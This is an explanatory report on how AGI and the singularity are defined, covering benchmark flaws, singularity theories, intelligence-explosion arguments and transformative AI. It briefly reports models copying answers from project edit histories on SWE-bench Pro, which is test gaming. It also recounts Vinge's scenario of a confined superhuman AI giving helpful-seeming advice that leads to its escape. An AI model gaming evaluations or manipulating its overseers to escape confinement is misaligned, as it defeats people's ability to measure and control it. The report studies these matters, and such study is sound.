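ARC Prize has a good answer for the tests so far, because it has kept the same definition of AGI and describes each test as a way to find what is still missing. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It also has evidence that the first two tests missed something. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours by their correct code numbers, although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain the code. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training must have included a lot of ARC-AGI material. If so, a high score could reflect long practice on similar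 puzzles, the opposite of what Chollet wanted to measure.

In March 2026, ordinary people could learn the games in ARC-AGI-3, but the best models could not and scored very low. OpenAI's experiment with Sol showed that some of this apparent gap came from a harness that kept erasing the model's memory, so the low scores are weaker evidence than they first seemed that the older tests had missed something.

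The next test may be harder to defend. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on its 2025 competition, states that every version of the benchmark is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". After Astra's result, the foundation said it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. Most people can't do either on demand, so ARC Prize really would be moving the goalposts if it treated failure at them as a sign that a system falls short of a typical human.

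A test can also help rule AGI out without being able to confirm it, and the problem comes when someone treats passing it as sufficient. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, makes this argument about ARC-AGI-2. The test was a low bar, so failing it counted against a system, but even a score of 100% would not have shown that the system was AGI. ARC Prize's own caution about Astra follows the same logic.

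### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Software engineering is a more practical skill than solving grid puzzles, and SWE-bench Verified was its standard test for about 18 months. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. A model has to write a fix that passes a set of automatic checks.

Some problems in the original SWE-bench were impossible to solve, so OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) offered a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. By early 2026, progress on this version had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wondered whether the models or the remaining problems were the cause.

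*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a check so narrow that it rejected working fixes because they didn't match some detail of the original programmer's solution.

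OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole test. But about 82 of the 500 problems were still faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score roughly 84%. The best models were already at 81%, so nearly all the remaining room for improvement may have been in faulty problems.

Faulty problems are especially damaging to thresholds, because thresholds tend to sit near the top of the scale. When models were scoring 30%, a test with 82 bad problems could still show which model was better. At 80%, the bad problems may cause a large share of the failures. A model could also get past 84% by remembering the original fixes. The problems come from public code that developers often train models on, and OpenAI found signs that models had learned from the solutions.

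OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test from Scale AI with 731 public problems in several programming languages. It audited that test later in 2026, and its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying answers from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

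### Whether a test measures what its name promises

A test with flawless questions and secret answers can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists would say such a test has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model would do with awkward numbers.

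That example comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers often couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

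Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and ranked the models on each one. They then left out eight benchmarks that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the models in a similar order. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should agree less closely, because a model could be better at one ability than the other.

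Capability tests of the same ability ranked AI models similarly, as expected, but tests of different abilities mostly did too. Rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. In a comparison of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Tests graded by another AI model tended to produce similar rankings, whatever they were supposed to measure.

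One of the tests, BBQ, which is meant to detect social bias, shows how this can happen. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy scores correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

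Desai and colleagues draw cautious conclusions from this. They didn't separate out a general ability that might drive performance on many tests, so reasoning and knowledge could be distinct abilities that happen to improve together in current models. They also left out tests that need more than one exchange with the model, so their results don't apply directly to ARC-AGI-3. Still, the study is a warning for anyone who wants to define AGI by passes on many tests, because ten passes may be evidence of only one ability measured ten times.

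ARC-AGI-3 has a validity problem of its own. It is supposed to measure how efficiently a system learns, but its score counts only moves and leaves out the time and money spent on thinking. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. So Astra learns more efficiently than a person by move count, but not by cost.

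### Training for the threshold

Once people treat a score as a milestone, developers have a reason to train for it. This training can raise a model's score even if the test never leaks and the model hasn't seen the real questions. ARC Prize explains how it could work for grid puzzles. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the same style, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically and trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the puzzles in the hidden test resemble ones the model has already trained on.

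When OpenAI announced o3's results on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Sam Altman said that the company hadn't targeted the test. Gary Marcus objected in *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread* that he believed o3 had trained on hundreds of the public examples, while people need no such preparation. Training on examples that the test's designers released for that purpose is common and isn't cheating, but it changes what the score measures, from how well a system handles something new to how well it handles something it has practised.

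Developers can also raise a score after training by rerunning a test under different conditions and publishing the best result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft of the Astra announcement listed an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6% and the published version listed 99.9%. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's results, at different effort settings. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called the wider pattern of shifting figures "benchmaxxing". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has called companies' claims to have reached AGI "benchmark hacking". The Next Web reports that Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave Fortune a more innocent explanation: settings and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch.

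The difference between scores of 98.6% and 99.9% hardly matters to someone choosing a model, but if a contract set the threshold at 99%, only the higher score would meet it.

### Scores and useful work

Most of these problems would be tolerable if benchmark scores closely tracked usefulness. The best evidence on whether they do would come from a study that measured the same models on standard tests and in real jobs. Comparing abstract tests with tests of realistic work provides weaker evidence, because neither measures performance in a real job.

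Astra's results are mixed on this point. Its ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times Sol's under the same harness. But Live Science reports that Astra did significantly worse than Sol on GDPval-AA v2, which uses workplace tasks from 44 occupations. The Next Web puts the drop at around 80 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that Sol should win about 61% of direct comparisons. Astra also slipped on customer support for banks and on scientific programming. However, it gained about 80 points on a different test of long office projects, so its improvement was not limited to puzzles.

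OpenAI didn't publish a result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks. A post on the software blog Tech Trenches treats the omission as significant because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. The post concedes that even a high score wouldn't have settled whether Astra is AGI. GDPval consists of single tasks, while most jobs involve months of connected work.

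Some evidence suggests a closer link between scores and usefulness. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes a test that OpenAI built from errands its users wanted help with, such as planning meals for a parent with diabetes. Users wrote both the tasks and the marking criteria. Astra scored 80% overall, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3%. This is a large gain on tasks people want done, although OpenAI ran the test and sells the model.

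Zvi Mowshowitz, an experienced user, had the opposite impression of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, he judged it more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful, and he mostly kept using a competitor. This is one person's opinion, but it concerns his daily work, which a benchmark can only approximate.

### The case for benchmarks, and what repairs can do

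Benchmarks can give earlier warning than the alternatives. Until 2024, models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 even as they grew much larger. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, did far better. ARC Prize argues that this jump signalled the arrival of a new kind of system, about a year before coding tools based on it became widespread. Someone watching only for effects on the economy would have noticed the change later.

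Benchmarks are also cheap and repeatable. A full run of Astra cost tens of thousands of dollars, far less than developing the model cost, and ARC Prize could run it twelve times under controlled conditions. Because everyone can use the same questions, a buyer or a regulator can compare models from rival companies without relying on their advertising. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes testing every model with a uniform set-up for this reason.

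The failures described above also count partly in favour of benchmarks, because people found them by auditing the tests, and nobody can audit an executive's feeling that AGI has arrived. OpenAI could find the faulty coding problems because each one was written down and engineers could examine it. Desai and colleagues could test what benchmarks measure because researchers can compare models' scores. They have released their data so that others can check new tests the same way.

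Leaked and faulty questions are the easiest problems to fix. Benchmark designers can limit leaks by keeping most questions hidden. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. Expert review can fix faulty questions if it is funded, though it is slow and expensive. SWE-bench suggests that one round of review isn't enough, since a checked version and its recommended successor both turned out to have serious faults.

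Hidden questions help less against targeting. ARC Prize made the hidden games unlike the public ones so that practising on the public set would be less useful. It also released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that scores on them are meaningless. Developers can still train on invented games in the same general style, and they can learn the style of each new test as it comes out. A hidden test probably stops being informative eventually, though later than a public one.

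A fixed harness makes comparisons between models fair, but it doesn't settle where the threshold should be, because somebody has to choose the harness, and that choice changed Astra's score by 37 points. The parties to a contract could name a harness in advance and have a clear rule, but its result would depend partly on a software decision that has little to do with what they meant by AGI.

When a benchmark saturates, researchers can replace it with a harder one. This works well enough for measuring progress, but a threshold has to stay fixed. Parties who keep the old test in their agreement may be relying on one that its designers have abandoned, and adopting the new test would change the agreement.

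Combining many tests makes a score less dependent on any one of them, but the score then depends on which tests are included. At its release, Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score published by Artificial Analysis, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index with harder tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which uses version 5 of the index, lists Astra at 57 and Fable 5.1 at 49, so Astra's score fell by four points while it moved into an eight-point lead. A definition of AGI as a score of 60 would therefore have had to specify the version of the index.

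Construct validity is the hardest of the five problems to fix using benchmarks alone. More tests won't solve it if they share the same weakness, such as short tasks with a definite right answer. Researchers can check whether two tests of reasoning agree, but to learn whether either one predicts how a model will perform in a law office, they have to observe models working in one.

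## What the singularity has been taken to mean

The best-known early use of "singularity" for the effects of technology described people's lives, whereas a benchmark score describes a machine. Later writers applied the word to machine intelligence, the limits of prediction and growth curves. Sandberg (2009) reports in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that writers mixed these meanings so freely that some critics wanted to drop the term, much as Toner wants to drop "AGI".

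### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In *John von Neumann*, an account of the mathematician's life and work, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with him about accelerating technology and "changes in the mode of human life". These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

This is Ulam's summary of a conversation, though people often quote it as von Neumann's own statement. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things. The passage doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on the theory of computing and automata. In this oldest sense of the singularity, technology brings the ordinary course of human affairs to an end.

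In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He also expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way", but he treated this as a consequence rather than part of the definition.

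Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes a 1983 article in which he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, because nobody could predict what lay beyond it. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, describes science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully and kept reaching a future they couldn't imagine, sooner each time. He defined the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

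Vinge listed four ways the singularity could come about: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. The last needs no AI, so a singularity in Vinge's sense could happen without AGI.

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* defined the singularity by its effect on human life. As Transpolitica quotes him, it is a future period in which technological change will be so fast and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expected the change to affect everything from business models to death. The definition excludes temporary shocks, but it sets no threshold for how deep the change must be.

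Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045, according to LessWrong's *Singularity*. Transpolitica describes a common argument for that date, which extends the trend in computing hardware until a $1,000 computer matches all human brains combined. Even if that forecast were right, it would only predict when computers will reach that point. Human life might be transformed well before then or long afterwards.

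### Three schools and nine senses

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist at MIRI, sorts discussions of the singularity into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

- **Accelerating change** is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so people should expect more change in the future than they have seen in the past. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, and people can therefore predict when particular inventions will arrive.
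- **The event horizon** is Vinge's school. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after that is completely unpredictable, since predicting a smarter mind would take an equally smart one.
- **The intelligence explosion** is Good's school. Its core claim is that smarter minds can create still smarter ones. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process produces superintelligence.

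Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of computer chips' capacity) to 2099 contradicts the event horizon school by assuming that the future is predictable, and the intelligence explosion school by assuming that superhuman minds won't speed up chip design.

The strong event horizon claim is the hardest of the three to believe. An ordinary chess player couldn't have predicted Deep Blue's next move but could sensibly have bet on the computer to win. Transpolitica makes a similar point with a nuclear bomb whose trigger depends on random radioactive decay, since people know what the explosion will do even though they can't know when it will happen.

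The core claim of accelerating change is also open to question when applied to daily life. A reader of an essay by the futurist Max More compared two 50-year periods. Between 1925 and 1975, people gained television, air conditioning and a houseful of appliances. Since 1975, they have gained the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. It isn't obvious that the second period changed life more. More's page also includes a reply that the picture is unclear, and that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend rather than a smooth continuation.

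Ulam's account and Kurzweil's definition both define the singularity by a change in how people live, but none of the three schools does. Sandberg's longer list of nine senses from the literature includes this kind of definition. The last column here, added for this report, sorts the nine senses by subject.

| Sense | What happens | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Growth and human life |
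| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology | Growth |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Intelligence |
| D. Superintelligence | Somebody creates a smarter-than-human intelligence | Intelligence |
| E. Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee the future | Predictability |
| F. Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, such as posthumans succeeding humanity | Human life |
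| G. Complexity disaster | Society becomes more productive but less stable, until a crisis forces a change | Human life |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | Growth |
| I. Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast within a finite time | Growth |

Some of these senses are close to opposites. Under sense H, the singularity is the moment when progress begins to slow, and it could already be behind us. Sandberg describes an attempt by D. J. LePoire to fit this kind of curve to the history of physics. The midpoint came out at 1925, so physics would have had its singularity about a century ago. (The statistician Cosma Shalizi has also claimed that the singularity is past, on quite different grounds.)

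### Growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value becomes infinite. Sense I uses the term in this literal way. Two imaginary economies, both starting at size 1 and growing by 2% a year at first, show what this would involve.

The first economy grows exponentially. It follows the equation dy/dt = a·y, where y is its size, t is the time in years and a is 0.02, so it always grows at 2% of its current size per year. It doubles about every 35 years and can become enormous, but its size is finite on every date.

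The second economy follows dy/dt = a·y². Its growth rate rises with its size, from 2% a year at size 1 to 4% at size 2 and 20% at size 10. Since 1/y starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 every year, it reaches zero in year 50, when y = 1/(1 − 0.02t) becomes infinite.

| Year | Size under dy/dt = 0.02y | Size under dy/dt = 0.02y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 |
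| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 49.9 | 2.71 | 500 |
| 50 | 2.72 | Infinite |

The second economy takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years because each takes half as long as the one before. After ten years, though, the two economies differ by only about 2%, and a statistician with slightly noisy data might be unable to tell them apart.

Sandberg gives a general version, dX/dt = g·X^φ, where X might be the stock of knowledge, g is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up further discovery. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, X becomes infinite in a finite time, although that can take centuries. For example, if X starts at 1, g is 0.02 per year and φ is 1.1, X becomes infinite in year 500.

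Human population once seemed to follow this sort of curve. Sandberg summarises a model by the economist Michael Kremer that explains why it might. Technology determines how many people the land can feed, and more people produce more inventions, which allow the land to feed still more. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its size, as the second economy does. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a famous model from 1960 in which the population would become infinite by 2026.

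The population stopped following the curve around 1970, and by 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. No real quantity can follow such a curve forever, because people can only have children so fast and any physical process needs energy and materials. Even exponential growth can't continue forever if it depends on physical resources. Sandberg notes that a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would reach a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential.

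The model can still be informative. Sandberg compares it to theories of gravity, which also produce infinities. Physicists take those infinities as a sign that the theory has reached its limits. If a growth model fits the past well and becomes infinite in year 50, something it leaves out has to become important before then. With population, technology kept improving but no longer led to faster population growth. Francis Heylighen interprets this as a shift towards having fewer children and investing more in each, which is itself a change in how people live.

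The impossibility of infinite growth is therefore a weak objection to the idea of a singularity in general. Sandberg found few if any people who considered sense I plausible. Kurzweil's curve rises faster than an exponential but stays finite, and he tentatively rejected anything steeper because infinite information seemed very unlikely.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes the intelligence explosion to be the core meaning of the term, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. An AI++ would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

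1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans, before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He adds the condition "absent defeaters" to every step of the argument, where defeaters include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. A nuclear war could therefore stop the process without showing that the argument was wrong.

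One of his reasons for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He supports the second on the grounds that computer technology tends to improve. He relies on Good's reasoning for the third. He measures intelligence by behaviour, so he doesn't have to settle Searle's question of whether machines really understand anything.

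Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines become faster but not necessarily cleverer. If human-level machines took two years to double computing speed, the faster machines could double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total.

Good's reasoning has a gap at the third premise, because a better machine may be only slightly better. Suppose each generation designs a more intelligent successor, but the gain starts at 10% and halves each time. The machines would improve forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the original, so an explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly.

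Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford, criticizes these growth assumptions. He is willing to grant that machines could have general intelligence and approach the human level. But a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years, so most proponents assume growth like that of the second economy. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than its defenders have offered.

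Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more money and people into it. Thorstad expects AI systems that do research to face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

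This evidence counts against some of the older models. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff assumed that doubling the number of researchers working on computers would halve the time it takes computing power per dollar to double. He also assumed that AI systems would join the researchers once they reached roughly human level. In Sandberg's calculations with this model, the research community becomes infinite in less than five years if spending on AI is high, and in a little over 21 years with a hundredth of the spending. If ideas get harder to find, as they did for chips, these times are much too short, and the explosion may never happen.

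But diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, because AI could also increase the amount of research. Suppose AI systems take a year to double their research ability, and then get through twice as much research each year. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research, it will take only nine months. As long as this pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the whole series fits into four years. If each doubling instead requires 2.5 times as much research as the last, it takes 25% longer, and progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so the disagreement is about whether they get harder faster than research effort grows.

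AI might increase research effort much faster than the chip industry could. Chip companies had to hire and train their extra engineers, but people can copy a trained machine, as Solomonoff pointed out. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns.

He also raises bottlenecks as an objection. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's work but not the last tenth, the program can never run more than ten times as fast. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* offers a partial answer by distinguishing three feedback loops, in which AI could improve AI software, chip technology, or chip production. If better software alone isn't enough for an explosion, adding the other two loops might be. However, these two are slower, especially chip production, which requires new factories.

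Thorstad is right that Good's argument doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion would happen, but his own evidence doesn't rule one out. Yudkowsky, one of the idea's main advocates, later called the returns on machine self-improvement an open problem. Good's argument concerns a loop that could begin only once machines were doing the research, so Sandberg thinks data on past growth probably can't confirm or refute it.

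### Superhuman minds and changed lives

Vinge knew Ulam's account and thought von Neumann was "thinking of normal progress". For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was "the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He described such a future, in which people failed to automate the design of better hardware and computers became very powerful but then stopped improving. He wrote that this would probably seem like a golden age, but would also be the end of progress.

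But a golden age could still be a singularity in the sense that Ulam reported. If ordinary human scientists, using narrow programs, developed cheap fusion power, factories that run without workers, and medicine that keeps people healthy to the age of 150, then careers, pensions and inheritance would all have to change, and a family might have six living generations. Human affairs as we know them might well not continue, even if no machine or person were more intelligent than the cleverest people today.

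Vinge could reply that people would never absorb so many inventions. If so, their lives would change less than their technology, and the singularity in human life wouldn't happen either. History gives some reason to doubt that reply. People took up farming and later industry without superhuman help, and both led to much faster growth in the economist Robin Hanson's reconstruction of economic history.

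A superhuman mind could also exist without changing how people live. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine far more intelligent than any human, keeps it disconnected from the outside world, asks it some questions about prime numbers and destroys it after a week. The machine would have the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered essential to the singularity, but nobody outside the laboratory would notice any difference.

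Vinge thought that confinement of this kind would fail in practice. He asks the reader to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly. If one of them hesitated for ten seconds, the prisoner would have almost four months to plan, and would eventually offer helpful advice that also led to escape. Chalmers also expects systems with superintelligent behaviour to transform the world. They may both be right, but these are predictions about what a superhuman mind would cause, so someone can disagree with them without misunderstanding the word "singularity".

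Unpredictability can also occur without either of the others. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which prices and quantities in a market keep adjusting to each other. Under some conditions the market becomes chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting data grow exponentially and forecasts fail after a certain time. The model involves no superhuman mind, and people's lives might be much the same at any of the possible prices.

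Transpolitica tries to avoid choosing among the main ideas by combining them in one definition. It defines the singularity as an unprecedented break in human history that is caused by AI comprehensively more intelligent than humans, completed within about a decade, and practically impossible to foresee. This describes a dramatic event clearly enough, but it excludes some equally important ones, such as superhuman AI remaking human life over 50 years, which could be just as profound as the same change over ten.

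## Defining AGI by changes in the human environment

Defining AGI or the singularity by a change in how people live requires several choices, one of which is a time limit like Transpolitica's decade. The general proposal is that AGI, or the singularity, has arrived once AI has changed the human environment by more than a set amount. It is hard to find anyone who states it in exactly those words, so it is better to treat it as a family of views. These include Kurzweil's definition of the singularity and transformative AI, which is the best developed of them.

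### What a usable version has to fix

"More than a set amount" doesn't specify how large the change must be, how fast, how broad, how hard to reverse, or how much of it AI must have caused. The table gives one version that specifies all five. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them.

| Part | What it settles | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How far conditions must move | An indicator counts if it is at least double, or at most half, what it would have been without AI |
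| Speed | How quickly they must move | The gap opened within 20 years |
| Breadth | How much of life must change, and for how many people | At least six of eight indicators count, in countries with at least half of the world's population |
| Irreversibility | Whether people could go back | The gap has lasted five years, and an independent panel judges that no government could close it within another ten |
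| Cause | How to separate AI from everything else | Statisticians estimate each indicator's value without AI, using a method agreed in advance |

The eight indicators could include two for each kind of surroundings. Energy use and living space per person would cover material conditions, while hours of paid work and wages' share of national income would cover economic ones. For institutions, statisticians could measure how much teaching people still do and how many benefit claims are still decided by officials. The amount of farmland and carbon emissions would cover ecological conditions.

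Suppose adults would average 24 hours of paid work a week without AI. The indicator counts if they actually work 10 hours, which is less than half of 24, but not if they work 15. If hours fall to 10 mainly because the population has aged, the estimate without AI might be 12 instead of 24, so the indicator wouldn't count.

Showing that AI caused the changes is probably the hardest part of applying the definition, since nobody can observe the same world without AI. Early on, economists could compare places that use a lot of AI with places that use little. But if AI changes life nearly everywhere, few unaffected places will be left to compare, so estimates of AI's effect will be least reliable when the definition is closest to being met.

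The change must be broad, or the definition would apply to every successful product. According to Transpolitica, Singularity University, which runs courses on new technology, uses "singularity" for any rapid disruption like the one digital photography brought to film. The switch to digital photography was fast and permanent, but it left most of life unchanged.

Somebody also has to choose the numbers used in an environmental definition. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI decides when people can say it has arrived, which can affect company valuations and trigger regulation. He wants the public to ask who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it. An environmental definition has the advantage that much of the evidence would come from public statistics rather than from the company that built the model, but the choice of indicators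 would still be open to lobbying.

### Transformative AI

The idea of transformative AI came out of Open Philanthropy's plan to make the risks of advanced AI a funding priority. Open Philanthropy judged causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply, so Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, began with the most significant developments in history and considered whether AI could match them. He used the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he thought had permanently changed the nature of civilisation, as the standard in his rough definition of transformative AI.

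Karnofsky knew that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later becomes widely credited as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its total wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
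- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI advances far enough to become the main driver of such a transition.

The condition about jobs is a capability definition, since machines could meet it while every employer went on hiring people. The condition about scientists mixes capability with actual change, because the transition must happen but the machines need only be able to do the research alone. Karnofsky notes that human scientists might still take part and speed up the work.

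An AI system that could do most jobs but was never used outside a laboratory would therefore meet the detailed definition but not the rough one. Karnofsky accepts that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. This prediction about adoption assumes that the economy will change a great deal once machines can do most jobs at a competitive price.

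The jobs condition refers to the tasks people did in 2016, which keeps the threshold fixed. If it referred to whatever tasks people were doing at the time, the threshold could move further away each time machines advanced, because people move to other tasks. Machines now do most of the farm labour that occupied people in 1800, for example, yet people still have jobs.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a broader term than AGI in most respects. He describes a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, speeding up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. The system might be very bad at everything else, in which case it would be transformative but would not be AGI under most capability definitions.

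Other researchers have tried to quantify the change. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defines transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. Many narrow programs could together meet this definition without any of them being general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers often use as a criterion a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive work. These criteria are easier to check than a comparison with the industrial revolution, but they cover only the economic part of the human environment.

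### How large a revolution

Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who come across Karnofsky's rough definition misunderstand it. They have heard business leaders talk about a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller, and assume transformative AI is the same thing.

To show the difference, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger than any other on the chart. The Black Death, the two world wars, the scientific revolution, and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions all made much less difference to these measures. The agricultural revolution is missing because it mostly happened before written records. By this standard, a technology as important as electricity could still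 fall well short of transformative.

In a footnote for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser makes another clarification that is important for an environmental definition. When he and his colleagues said that AI might have an impact on this scale within a few decades, they meant that developments in AI might have more or less "locked in" the outcome by then, not necessarily that people would already have felt the impact. He suggests that the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of its effects on the world came later.

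This means the definition could date AGI to when life has changed, which anyone with good statistics can check, or to when the change becomes inevitable. The second date is earlier and more useful, but nobody can determine it by observation alone. An observer in 1810 would have seen some steam engines and cotton mills, but would have needed a theory of economic history to know what they would lead to.

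### Degrees of transformation

Karnofsky's definition also has no room for smaller changes, although people regularly call these transformative too. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, complain that earlier definitions are ambiguous. One of them refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without explaining what would be radical. They propose three levels:

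- **Narrowly transformative AI** could lead to practically irreversible change in one area, such as warfare or education. Their historical comparison is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- **Transformative AI** could lead to practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life. Electricity and the internal combustion engine did this.
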